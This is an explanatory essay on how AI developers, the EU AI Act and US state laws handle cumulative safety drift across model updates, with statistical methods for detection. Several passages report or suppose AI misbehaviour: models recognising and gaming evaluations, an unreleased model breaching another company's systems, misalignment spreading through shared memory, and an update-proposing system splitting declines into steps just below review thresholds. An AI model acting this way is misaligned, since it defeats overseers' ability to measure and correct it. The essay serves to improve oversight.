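To check the first condition, Google DeepMind staff compare the new version with the last one that underwent a critical capability assessment. Suppose an assessed model scores 60 on a test, a 5-point gain counts as material, and each of ten updates adds 1 point. The model reaches 65 at the fifth update, which is a material gain. If the company reassesses it then, the rise to 70 at the tenth update is another material gain.

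The baseline therefore stays fixed between assessments, as it does for a medical device between FDA clearances. But the fifth update triggers an assessment only if it also meets the second condition, and the framework gives no figure for either condition. Google DeepMind can run a few automated tests to confirm that a model remains below the danger levels, then decide that it needs no full assessment. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the updated framework an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

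The two conditions also concern what a model can do, so an update that made a model more deceptive but no more capable would not meet the first condition, although Google DeepMind also monitors its models after release. The company sets its alert thresholds below the danger levels and can lower them if progress speeds up, which gives some protection against gains in capability between assessments.

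### OpenAI's thresholds and stages

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It applies to any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address. The thresholds, called High and Critical, describe abilities a model might have and do not depend on the previous model.

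Under this rule, ten updates that move a model towards the High threshold should eventually require a full evaluation, even if each gain is small. The threshold stays fixed as changes accumulate, like the pressure limit for a nuclear containment. The rule is less useful for changes that do not move a model closer to a threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework that year and instead addressed it through its terms of service and monitoring.

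OpenAI has tightened its process since July 2026, when one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes three stages. OpenAI first keeps a model in an isolated research environment, then lets employees use it for practical work, and finally releases it. The model must pass a safety review before each move, and OpenAI has begun to use safety cases.

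At each stage, OpenAI considers whether all the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Asking this is a better way to catch cumulative drift than asking whether a version is worse than the last one. But OpenAI asks it when a model reaches a new stage, rather than on a set date. If each of the ten updates has to pass through all three stages, OpenAI will repeatedly assess their combined effect. If an update to a released model can stay in the final stage, the developers still need a separate rule for when to review it.

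### Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 "very low" in July 2026 and that of Opus 5.5 "low" in September. Alignment risk is the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions and causes serious harm. The newer model may be more dangerous, but the higher rating could also have other causes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares the model with different predecessors, depending on the question:

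| Question | Compared with | Anthropic's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability | Fable 5 | Not more capable |
| Automating AI research | Mythos 5 | Comparable |
| Risk from chemical and biological weapons | Mythos 5 | No higher |
| Cyber capabilities | Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 | Stronger than Opus 4.8, weaker than Mythos 5 |
| Response to harmful requests | Opus 4.8 | Comparable |

Anthropic rated Opus 5's alignment risk "very low" by comparing it with Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall, showed no new worrying tendencies, and did not seem better at hiding its actions in ways that would change the assessment.

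This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, and Anthropic tested Opus 5 extensively. The model scored better than its predecessors on an automated audit of its behaviour, and monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked, similar to the rate for Mythos 5. But the rating is only as reliable as the earlier assessment of Fable 5. Anthropic may also skip some of its most demanding investigations for models that do not advance the frontier, such as trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks.

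The August Risk Report came out between the two releases. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. That description fits the sabotage risk that Anthropic's alignment assessments focus on. In its system cards, Anthropic explains how a new model changes the most recent Risk Report, so the assessment of Opus 5.5 would have started from "low".

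The change in wording therefore shows that Anthropic became less confident between July and September, but not that Opus 5.5 is riskier than Opus 5. If Anthropic had reassessed Opus 5 in September with the same evidence, it might have rated that model "low" too. As with a nuclear plant's revised risk model, a fair comparison would require assessing both versions in the same way.

The scale is also coarse, because risk can rise without a change of label. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's rating for that model as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". A reader who followed only the labels would have seen no change from the models before Mythos Preview to Opus 5, and then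 a sudden increase. Even a rough numerical estimate would have shown the earlier increases.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, an outside organization, questioned the methodology of the risk assessment in Anthropic's August report but agreed that the risk was low.

### The EU AI Act's two sets of rules

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models, which developers can build into many systems. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Once the duties for these systems apply, a "substantial modification" will require a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's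 intended purpose.

If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider described it in the technical documentation at the initial assessment. The documentation must also describe the measures that will keep the system compliant. The FDA's predetermined change control plans for medical software work in a similar way.

Suppose the provider of a recruitment program makes ten unplanned updates, each of which lowers the program's accuracy by half a point. The tenth version must meet the same requirements as the first. But the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number, and it has no rule for adding up the losses. The provider could therefore judge each loss too small to affect compliance, even though the total is 5 points.

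For a general-purpose model, the first legal question is whether an updated version counts as a new model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), everything the original provider develops from the same large pre-training run is one model, however many times it is updated. If that model has systemic risk, the provider must assess the risk continuously throughout the model's life, even if it calls each version a minor release.

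The guidelines use a different test when another company modifies the model. As a rough criterion, that company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company that makes ten modifications, each using 5% of the original amount, crosses the threshold if they are counted together, because they total 50%, but not if they are counted separately. If ten different companies each make one such modification to the previous company's version, each modification is well below the threshold.

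### The Code of Practice and its reference models

Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. METR's example framework, which draws mainly on the Code, describes how the duties would work in practice. A developer runs lighter tests at set points, such as each doubling of effective compute, each phase of further training, or before it gives the model new tools. It carries out the full process before putting the model on the market and again whenever there is a material change in any of the following:

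- The model's capabilities or tendencies.
- The tools and access it has, or how the developer configures it.
- The decision that its risks are acceptable, or the assumptions behind that decision.

This list is broader than Google DeepMind's conditions. A more sycophantic version of GPT-4o could have fallen under it without being more capable, if the developer had identified a systemic risk from manipulation. Because the list includes assumptions, it would also cover a case like the pharmacist who no longer has time to read the assistant's drafts.

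Under the Code, developers must also update their Model Report, the risk assessment they send to the Commission's AI Office, if something materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Since those reasons are in the existing report, developers would naturally compare the changed model with the version described there. But a developer who examines ten updates separately may decide each time that the reasons still hold.

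A date provides a second chance to catch the total. A developer must repeat the full process at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, unless one of these exceptions applies:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and access have not changed since the last Model Report or update to it.
- The developer will release a more capable model within a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

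The first exception does not apply after ten small updates, because the comparison is with the last report. The second exception usually leads to a full assessment of the replacement. The third could allow drift to continue, depending on which model is used as the reference.

Suppose a fully assessed model scores 60 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and a new version that scores 1 point higher counts as similarly safe and so skips full assessment. If each new version could be compared with the one just before it, ten such updates could raise the score to 70 without another full assessment.

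The Code's appendix on reference models appears to rule out the simplest form of this chain. A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have completed the full assessment process, with risks judged acceptable and a Model Report sent to the AI Office. A model excused from the full process because it was similar to another should therefore not qualify. Developers must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty and consider other known differences that could increase risk.

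Some drift is still possible, because a developer can fully assess the model that scores 70, judge its risks acceptable and use it as a new reference. This counts as re-baselining only if the developer assesses the new model thoroughly instead of reusing most of the old model's evidence. A model from before July 2025 can qualify as a reference without a full assessment under the Code, but the developer must have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The chain could therefore also start from a model that nobody assessed to the same standard.

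### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a series of small updates can bring a model under the law. For example, if a developer trains a model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and each update uses another 0.02 × 10²⁶, the sixth update takes the total above the threshold.

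The law does not do this when it determines which updates need a new report. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. But the law leaves large developers to decide when a modification is substantial and to explain how they decide in their published safety frameworks. If a framework compares each version with the previous one, all ten updates could be released without a report. Comparing each version with the last reported one would catch the total change.

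Large developers must also review their frameworks at least once a year and regularly send summaries of catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models to the state. An annual review could show that a developer defines "substantial" too loosely, but it does not require a full assessment of each model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so it is likely to leave developers about as much discretion.

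Developers have written separate documents to explain how they meet these laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that covers California's law and the EU Code, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic has a similar compliance framework. Mowshowitz lists a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that this framework is weaker than the company's own policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. If a developer has two sets of triggers, a change that requires a new analysis under its voluntary policy may require nothing under the document that the law refers to.

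### Marginal risk and other companies' models

Even a full assessment can miss a growing danger if the assessor measures risk only against models that are already available. *Marginal risk* is the extra risk from releasing one more model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines a developer can use to measure it. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline is a world that already contains the riskiest models on the market.

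The post-AI baseline moves each time any company releases a riskier model. Suppose the yearly chance of a particular kind of attack is 1% without modern AI, and ten models from several companies each raise it by a tenth. After the last release, the chance is:

$$1\% \times 1.1^{10} \approx 2.6\%$$

Each company can truthfully report a risk increase of only 10%, but with a pre-AI baseline, the tenth company would report 159%. The paper warns that each model may therefore look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. It also finds that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

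Some developers use pre-AI baselines to define dangerous capabilities. METR's comparison of policies quotes OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used a baseline without generative AI for a similar threshold. But a company that finds its model has crossed such a threshold can still use a baseline that includes existing AI tools when deciding whether to release the model.

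For misuse risks, Google DeepMind's current framework lets the company conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if similarly capable models with few protections are already public. The company argues that some protections benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's framework sets conditions for adjusting its requirements in this way, including announcing the change publicly and keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

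Anthropic also argues more broadly that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. In its earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk of its own models acceptable regardless of what competitors did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause unilaterally under some conditions, and defends the change as a way to reduce risk.

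The argument is strongest when a company can't affect what others do. In the example, if the tenth company withholds its model, the yearly chance of an attack falls only from about 2.6% to 2.4%, and its users lose the model's benefits. If the other nine models are free to download, nobody can easily withdraw them. For the tenth company's decision alone, the post-AI comparison correctly estimates what a release would change.

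But one company's release can push competitors to respond, and they can then cite that release as part of their own baseline. A developer's own earlier models are also part of the baseline, so it could use the risk it created last year to make this year's increase look smaller. If five of the first nine models in the example were its own, it would have contributed to more than half of the increases it now treats as given.

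Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. It requires the company to acknowledge significant absolute risks even if its own contribution is small. If the company justifies going ahead partly by its low marginal risk when the industry's overall risk is high, it must compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. These rules make the overall risk harder to ignore, but they do not set a level at which Anthropic must stop.

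The paper on baselines recommends that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk before it becomes unacceptable. No developer can make that reduction alone, because most of the total may come from other companies' models. Anthropic suggests that outside bodies, ideally under national regulation, should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Such a body could also compare every company's models with the same fixed baseline.

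## How a line of AI models could be re-baselined

A developer could re-baseline a line of AI models in five steps. Parts of each step come from published proposals for AI or medical software, and the rest are inferences from practice in other industries.

| Step | From published proposals | Inferred from other industries |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the lineage | Methods for tracing which model came from which | One record that also covers prompts, tools, safety filters and approvals |
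| 2. Compare each update | A fixed set of tests for every new version | Comparison with the predecessor, the last fully assessed version and fixed requirements, all at once |
| 3. Set triggers | Full assessment after a set time, a gain in capability or too much drift | A limit on the number of updates, and several triggers used together |
| 4. Keep a change budget | A limit on wrong approvals | A limit on the total loss of safety |
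| 5. Assess the current model in full | A safety case that covers the whole system | Retesting old versions with current methods |

### Recording the lineage

*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) explains that fine-tuning changes a model's parameters and behaviour, which makes its lineage hard to verify afterwards. Developers should therefore keep a running record of fine-tuning, distillation, merges and shared training data, as well as the prompts, tools, safety filters and settings used with the model. Each entry should name the reviewer, the baseline they used and the assumptions behind the approval.

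For example, a developer might discover that the data it used to train model A contains harmful medical advice. It has since distilled B from A and merged B with C to make D. A record that tracked only weights would link D to B and C but not to A, because distillation passes on behaviour through training examples, not weights. The full record shows that A, B and D all need retesting.

Merges also complicate the count of changes. If B has had two updates since its last full assessment and C has had seven, a cautious developer would count the merged model, D, as the eighth update, because it contains all of C's changes. The developer would also compare D with the better parent on each safety test, so that merging a good model with a weak one doesn't lower the standard.

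Many developers don't even document a model's parent, the model it was built from. Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and *modelDNA* (2026) cites a study in which more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parentage. Developers can name a base model on the site, but Hugging Face does not verify the entry. Errors in these entries matter because a model can inherit its parent's weaknesses. According to research cited in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), attack prompts developed on a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed on unrelated models do.

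Outsiders can check part of the record. Traces of a parent model can survive fine-tuning, merging and compression, and *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) presents a method for tracing a distilled model's outputs to the models it learned from. But these methods can lead to false accusations of copying, and they can't show what a reviewer assumed. The system around the model is also hard to trace. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* examines public documentation from 13 providers and finds that no provider's documentation fully connects a published safety evaluation to the system users receive.

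### Three comparisons for each update

The comparison with the previous version helps a developer find which change caused a problem. The *AI Assurance* framework (2026) makes this easier by calling for a new model and a new prompt to be tested individually before they are tested together. The comparison with the last fully assessed version measures the total change since that assessment. The third comparison, with fixed requirements, remains usable after the baseline moves.

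An assistant that fails on 5% of safety prompts might be allowed to worsen by 2 percentage points between full assessments, up to an absolute limit of 8%. If it reaches 7% and the developer makes that version the new baseline, the 2-point allowance alone would permit 9%, but the absolute limit would still hold it to 8%.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of tests, including past failures, to run whenever the model, its prompts, its method of looking up documents or the document collection changes significantly. *RADE* (2026) adds a fresh set, which can reveal problems under new conditions. It also measures how often two consecutive versions choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering, declining to answer or passing the request to a person:

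$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*. If 20 of 1,000 outcomes change, *D* is 2%. Some of the changes may be improvements, so staff have to review all 20. They also have to check the content of the answers, because *D* does not change when a correct answer becomes a wrong one.

Ten updates with a *D* of 2% each could leave between 0% and 20% of the outcomes different from the original, depending on whether later updates reverse earlier changes. To find the total, the developer also has to calculate *D* between the last fully assessed version and the current one.

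### A decline too small to detect in one step

A model's score varies from one test to another even if the model stays the same. In the next example, a safety test has 1,000 prompts, the original model has a true failure rate of 5%, and each update raises that rate by half a point. With failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and *n* independently chosen prompts for each model, the standard error of the difference is:

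$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For the first update, this is about 1 percentage point, twice the decline. Researchers conventionally look for a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) equates with a 5% probability of a chance result. The table shows the expected results.

| Update | Failure rate | Gap from predecessor, in standard errors | Gap from original, in standard errors |
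|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6.0% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 7.5% | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 10.0% | 0.4 | 4.3 |

The failure rate has doubled, but a reviewer who compares each version only with its predecessor will usually find no significant difference. Comparing the latest version with the original on the same 1,000 prompts is enough to detect the 5-point gap. The developer would need about 31,000 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the first half-point increase.

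*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that using the same prompts for both versions reduces the standard error of the difference, because some prompts are difficult for both. If an update fixes 20 failures and introduces 25 new ones, the standard error falls to √45 / 1,000, or about 0.67 points, which is still larger than the half-point decline.

Kaplan recommends testing the unmodified model twice to see how much its results vary by chance. With 30 questions on each trait, asked in several wordings, his method could detect changes of about 3 points in a model that started near the top of the scale, and 6 to 11 points in noisier ones. Most of the noise came from the models, not the AI judge, so asking more questions would help more than finding a better judge.

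The developer should examine each measure separately, because an average can hide a large change. In Kaplan's preliminary run, harmful fine-tuning lowered the overall score for seven traits by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But the share of acceptable answers about self-interest, such as declining unnecessary resources, fell by about 18 points.

### False alarms from repeated testing

Repeated comparisons also produce false alarms. A developer that tracks 20 measures over ten updates makes 200 comparisons. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it should expect about ten false alarms even if the model never changes.

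One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. The gap must then reach 2.8 standard errors for ten comparisons and 3.7 for 200. In the example, the expected gap from the original would pass the usual threshold at the fifth update, the threshold for ten comparisons at the seventh, and the threshold for 200 at the ninth. The correction delays detection of the cumulative decline, but the expected gap from the previous version would not reach even the usual threshold.

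The thresholds also need to be based on enough data. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) reports a synthetic test with 12 signals whose alarm thresholds were based on only two healthy series. None of the signals had triggered a false alarm in those two series, but the combined system raised a false alarm 98.5% of the time on new healthy data.

Continuous monitoring makes the problem of false alarms worse. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined a common check that repeats the same statistical test as each new result arrives. The check raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. Li instead used a test that works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The tester starts with a stake of 1 unit, and if nothing has changed, the chance that the stake will ever reach 20 units is at most 5%, however often the tester looks.

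The original model should get a larger test than the updates, because an error in its score affects every later comparison. If it happened to fail on 4% of the prompts when its true failure rate was 5%, every later version would look about one percentage point worse relative to the original than it really was.

### Triggers for a full assessment

The policies and laws already in force mostly rely on elapsed time, computing power or a developer's judgement that a model has changed materially. A developer could combine several triggers and fully assess a model when it meets any one of them.

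| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | Ten since the last full assessment | One large change, or many changes bundled into one update |
| Elapsed time | Six months | Rapid change before the date |
| Measured change | A safety score 2 points worse | Problems that the tests don't cover |
| New capability or access | The model can now send emails | A loss of honesty or caution without any new capability |
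| Failed assumption | Reviewers have less than a minute per answer | Assumptions nobody wrote down or monitors |

The time between re-baselinings would have to vary with the risk. Six months may be reasonable for a program that drafts advertising text but too long for one that controls money or medical treatment.

Re-baselining after a set time also gives some protection against changes that a model's users don't know about. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) records database code from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The provider may have changed something without announcing it, though a single failure could also have been random variation. A company that counted only announced updates would have had no reason to test again.

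Somebody needs to watch for assumptions that fail. In the pharmacy example, software could have calculated the average time the pharmacist had for each draft and triggered an assessment when it fell below 100 seconds, long before it reached 7.2 seconds.

### Keeping a change budget

A developer could set a change budget of 2 percentage points for each important safety measure, counted from the last full assessment. The developer could combine this budget with the limit on wrong approvals that Feng and colleagues propose.

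The developer has to decide how to treat uncertainty. If it goes by the measured decline alone, the assistant in the earlier example would be expected to use up 2 points at the fourth update. A more cautious developer would charge the largest decline that the results plausibly allow, by adding 1.645 standard errors to the measured one. With 1,000 prompts, even the expected half-point decline in the first update would then count as more than 2 points. With 10,000 prompts, the third update would narrowly exceed the budget:

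$$1.5 + 1.645 \times 0.33 \approx 2.04$$

The cautious method therefore gives developers a reason to test more thoroughly, because better measurements allow more updates before a full assessment.

Each measure needs its own budget. Otherwise, better privacy could offset a greater willingness to give dangerous advice. The NRC likewise did not allow nuclear plants to offset a harmful change with an unrelated improvement.

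A developer could also add up the declines without subtracting later improvements. Suppose one update raises the failure rate by 1.5 points and the next lowers it by the same amount. The net change is zero, but the model may now fail on entirely different prompts than it did before the two updates. Tracking both net and total decline would catch this. The developer would have to allow for random variation when setting the budget for total decline, because it would gradually use up that budget even if the model stayed the same.

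Only a full assessment should refill the budget. If each approved update restored the full 2 points, the developer would have a moving baseline again.

### Rebuilding the safety case

In a full assessment, assessors should rebuild the safety case, starting from its assumptions, instead of adding a chapter about the latest update. Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise much of the work on AI safety cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) for trying to justify a system only when it is ready for release. In older industries, a safety case covers the system from early design to retirement.

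Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, argue for covering the whole system, including the people who use it, and for making the links between claims, assumptions and evidence traceable. For the pharmacy, one chain might run as follows:

- Claim: customers will not receive a wrong dose.
- Argument: a pharmacist finds and corrects wrong doses before the answers go out.
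- Assumption: the pharmacist has enough time to check each draft.
- Evidence: in a trial with 200 drafts a day, pharmacists found nearly all the errors.

At 4,000 drafts a day, the trial no longer supports the claim. The chain can hire more pharmacists, limit the service or find another reliable check, but it can't reuse the old evidence unchanged. The assessors should ask why each piece of evidence from earlier assessments still applies to the current system.

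They should also combine the unchanged tests with new ones. The old tests show whether the system has become worse at things the first assessors examined, while the new tests cover risks that have appeared or become better understood since then. As with a nuclear plant's revised risk model, the assessors have to run both versions through both tests. In this invented example, a new test includes long conversations:

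| Failure rate | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5% | 9% |
| Current model | 6% | 16% |

The old test shows a decline of only 1 point. Comparing the original published result with the latest one gives an apparent decline of 11 points, but 4 of those points arise because the new test is harder. On the new test, the latest model scores 7 points lower than the original.

*One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that even a small revision to the testing software can change which tests a model gets right when its weights stay the same. An AI judge can change too. To detect this, Li proposes having the current judge regularly re-rate a fixed set of answers that people have also rated. Because the answers and human ratings stay the same, any change in the judge's agreement with those ratings must come from the judge. In one experiment, this method identified an unannounced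 change of judge in all 60 runs.

### When tests stop working

A test is little use for comparing versions when they all get nearly everything right. If a model has no failures on 1,000 independent prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. A twentyfold rise, from 0.01% to 0.2%, could therefore go unnoticed because both versions could show no failures. Harder questions help, and Kaplan advises writing them so that the model's starting score isn't at either end of the scale.

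Tests can also leak into training data, or developers can gradually adapt their models to them. A secret set of new questions can reveal either problem, because the model will improve on the old questions but not on comparable new ones. If new test data are hard to obtain, *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to reuse one set. The developer learns only whether each update passed. Even then, ten updates have 1,023 possible tests, because the developer may propose a different update after a pass than after a failure. Dividing a 5% allowed error rate among all of them would make approval very difficult, so the method recovers some of the allowance when an update passes and accounts for similarities between updates.

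A steadily improving score across a line of models could mean that each version is safer, or that each is better at recognising the test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and learn when someone is evaluating them (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Kaplan cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to detect that it was being tested.

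Assessors can reduce this problem by drawing test questions unpredictably from real use and by examining the model's internal workings. Kaplan recommends both but did not test either against a model that deliberately hides its behaviour. If the assessors can't tell whether the model behaves the same way in use as in testing, they should leave that claim out of the safety case and rely on controls that would work even if the model behaved badly.

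### Missing models and related evaluators

A developer can compare an old model with a new one only if it keeps the old model working, along with its prompts, tools and settings. Outside evaluators usually lose access when a provider withdraws a version. Records of earlier tests disappear too. *Zeno* (2023) reports interviews with 18 practitioners, all of whom updated their models, and finds that the history of past performance was often fragmented or lost.

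Kaplan recommends keeping every reply from a test so that a better judge can rate it later. Assessors can then apply a new scoring method to the replies of a model that no longer exists, but they can't ask it new questions. A regulator could require developers to keep a working copy of each important model for a set number of years.

Adding up comparisons between surviving neighbouring models is a poor substitute for comparing the first and last models directly. If each of ten comparisons uses a different test and has an independent standard error of 1 point, the standard error of their sum is √10, about 3.2 points. In the earlier example, the direct comparison had a standard error of 1.2 points.

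The evaluator may also belong to the same lineage as the model, and an AI judge trained on the same data could share the model's mistakes. Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel if it rates both versions in the same way. That is true for a constant error, but the comparison will miss a change of a kind the judge can't detect. Suppose a developer trains both its assistant and its judge on answers that flatter users. The assistant becomes more flattering, and the judge does not lower its score.

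Li's fixed answers can reveal that the new judge has changed, but only if they include flattering answers that people have rated. Another safeguard is to use judges from unrelated developers, which the lineage record can help identify. Human reviewers should still check a sample, because developers may train unrelated models on much of the same internet text.

### Cost and the temptation to approve the decline

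Suppose a full assessment takes 40 staff-weeks and a routine review takes two. Ten full assessments would take 400 staff-weeks, while ten routine reviews followed by one full assessment would take 60. A developer can save more time by assessing a widely used ancestor and reusing the evidence for its descendants, as long as the developer shows which evidence still applies. Reuse works better for facts about the shared training data than for claims about how a particular company uses the model.

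Growing test sets cause another practical problem. One practitioner in *Zeno* said the test set would become so large that a limit of five failures made progress very hard. A developer will be tempted to remove difficult tests to get an update through. Some old tests become irrelevant, but someone outside the team seeking the release should decide which to drop, and the record should include the reason.

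The larger danger is that reviewers simply approve the decline when they carry out a full assessment. By then, customers may depend on the current system, and the people who approved every update may be reluctant to call the result unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that become a bureaucratic rubber stamp. According to Habli and colleagues, the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan highlighted this risk. They also acknowledge critics' complaint that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a method of regulation.

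A developer can make this less likely by fixing the requirements before it sees the results and by using assessors who did not approve the updates. The assessors should ask whether they would accept the system as a new product today. If they would not, the developer should repair it, restrict its use or return to an earlier version. The developer should also publish the total change since the first version, so that later re-baselining does not erase the history.

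### Models that keep learning in use

These steps assume that a developer releases separate versions, but with continual learning, a system changes as people use it. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels of continual learning. The system may adapt within one conversation, store information for later conversations, or change its parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds). The first two are already common in chatbots.

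The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses the term only for the third level. Its reason is that a developer can delete a harmful document from a system's memory but doesn't know how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its parameters. This is a good reason for stricter rules at the third level, but the first two levels can also change a system's behaviour, so a full assessment that always starts with an empty memory will miss part of what users experience.

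A learning system can drift without any attack. The Oxford article describes a hypothetical programming assistant that learns from users' reactions. Many people who object to its refusals have legitimate reasons, so it gradually learns to give in when users object. After six months, the original test of its refusals no longer reflects how it behaves.

The article suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its assessed state and automatically re-evaluating it if it exceeds that limit. It also suggests keeping detailed logs of what the model learned and separating the parts that learn from those that preserve safe behaviour. None of these methods is fully developed, according to the article. The fixed baseline could be a frozen copy of the released model, which evaluators can test alongside the current one.

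If a system learns separately from each user, a million users could end up with a million different versions. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test them all after every step. They propose giving copies of a system long series of simulated experiences before release. At regular intervals, evaluators switch off learning and test how the copies have changed. This also keeps the model from learning from the test itself, a problem the Oxford article raises. The results can help train a monitor that predicts how a system in use will change.

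Such predictions may fail. Tiny differences between two systems' experiences could grow into large ones in behaviour, as they do in weather forecasts. A system could also have several stable patterns of behaviour, only some of which appear in the simulations. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't know how common these problems will be, so they recommend testing today's systems to find out. In the meantime, a developer could limit learning to the period over which its predictions have proved reliable, and pause or reverse the learning if the predictions start to fail.

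Random checks can supplement the predictions. If one in 1,000 copies has developed a dangerous habit, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, though the test must also be able to detect the habit. The chance is much lower for a habit that affects only one copy in a million.

Other copies may become like that rare one. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes how goals and values could spread between copies through a shared memory. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. A developer should therefore include shared memories in the lineage record and be able to disconnect them during an investigation.

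### When AI systems propose the updates

An AI system that improves software or other models can propose changes much faster than people can review them. If it makes 200 changes in a week and the reviewers can examine 40, they must choose between slowing it down and approving most of its work without reading it. Even if they read all 200, they would still have 19,900 pairs of changes to check for interactions.

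*The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes a method for a codebase that repeatedly changes itself. Each round of changes ends with a check that the system is at least as good as it was before that round. The check is useful, but its baseline moves with each round, so small losses that one check misses can be missed by the next as well. The paper also cites an experiment in which AI repeatedly refined code samples. The average number of security vulnerabilities per sample rose from 2.1 in early rounds to 6.2 by rounds eight to ten.

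The proposer can also choose the size of each change. If reviewers look closely only at declines of more than 1 point, it can divide a 4-point decline into five steps of 0.8. It can do this without intending to deceive anyone. If developers train it to get proposals approved, training will favour whatever passes, including changes just below the threshold. Feng and colleagues note that the risk of bio-creep is especially high when a developer can adapt its proposals to earlier results. An AI system could adapt its proposals in this way thousands of times.

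Choosing the candidate model with the best test score can hide a decline, even when no candidate behaves deceptively. Suppose a system produces ten versions, each with a true failure rate of 6%, tests each on its own set of 1,000 prompts and submits the one with the lowest measured rate. By chance, that measured rate will be about 4.8% on average. If the original model's rate was 5%, reviewers will see an improvement, although the true rate has risen by one percentage point. They can correct this by retesting the chosen version on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

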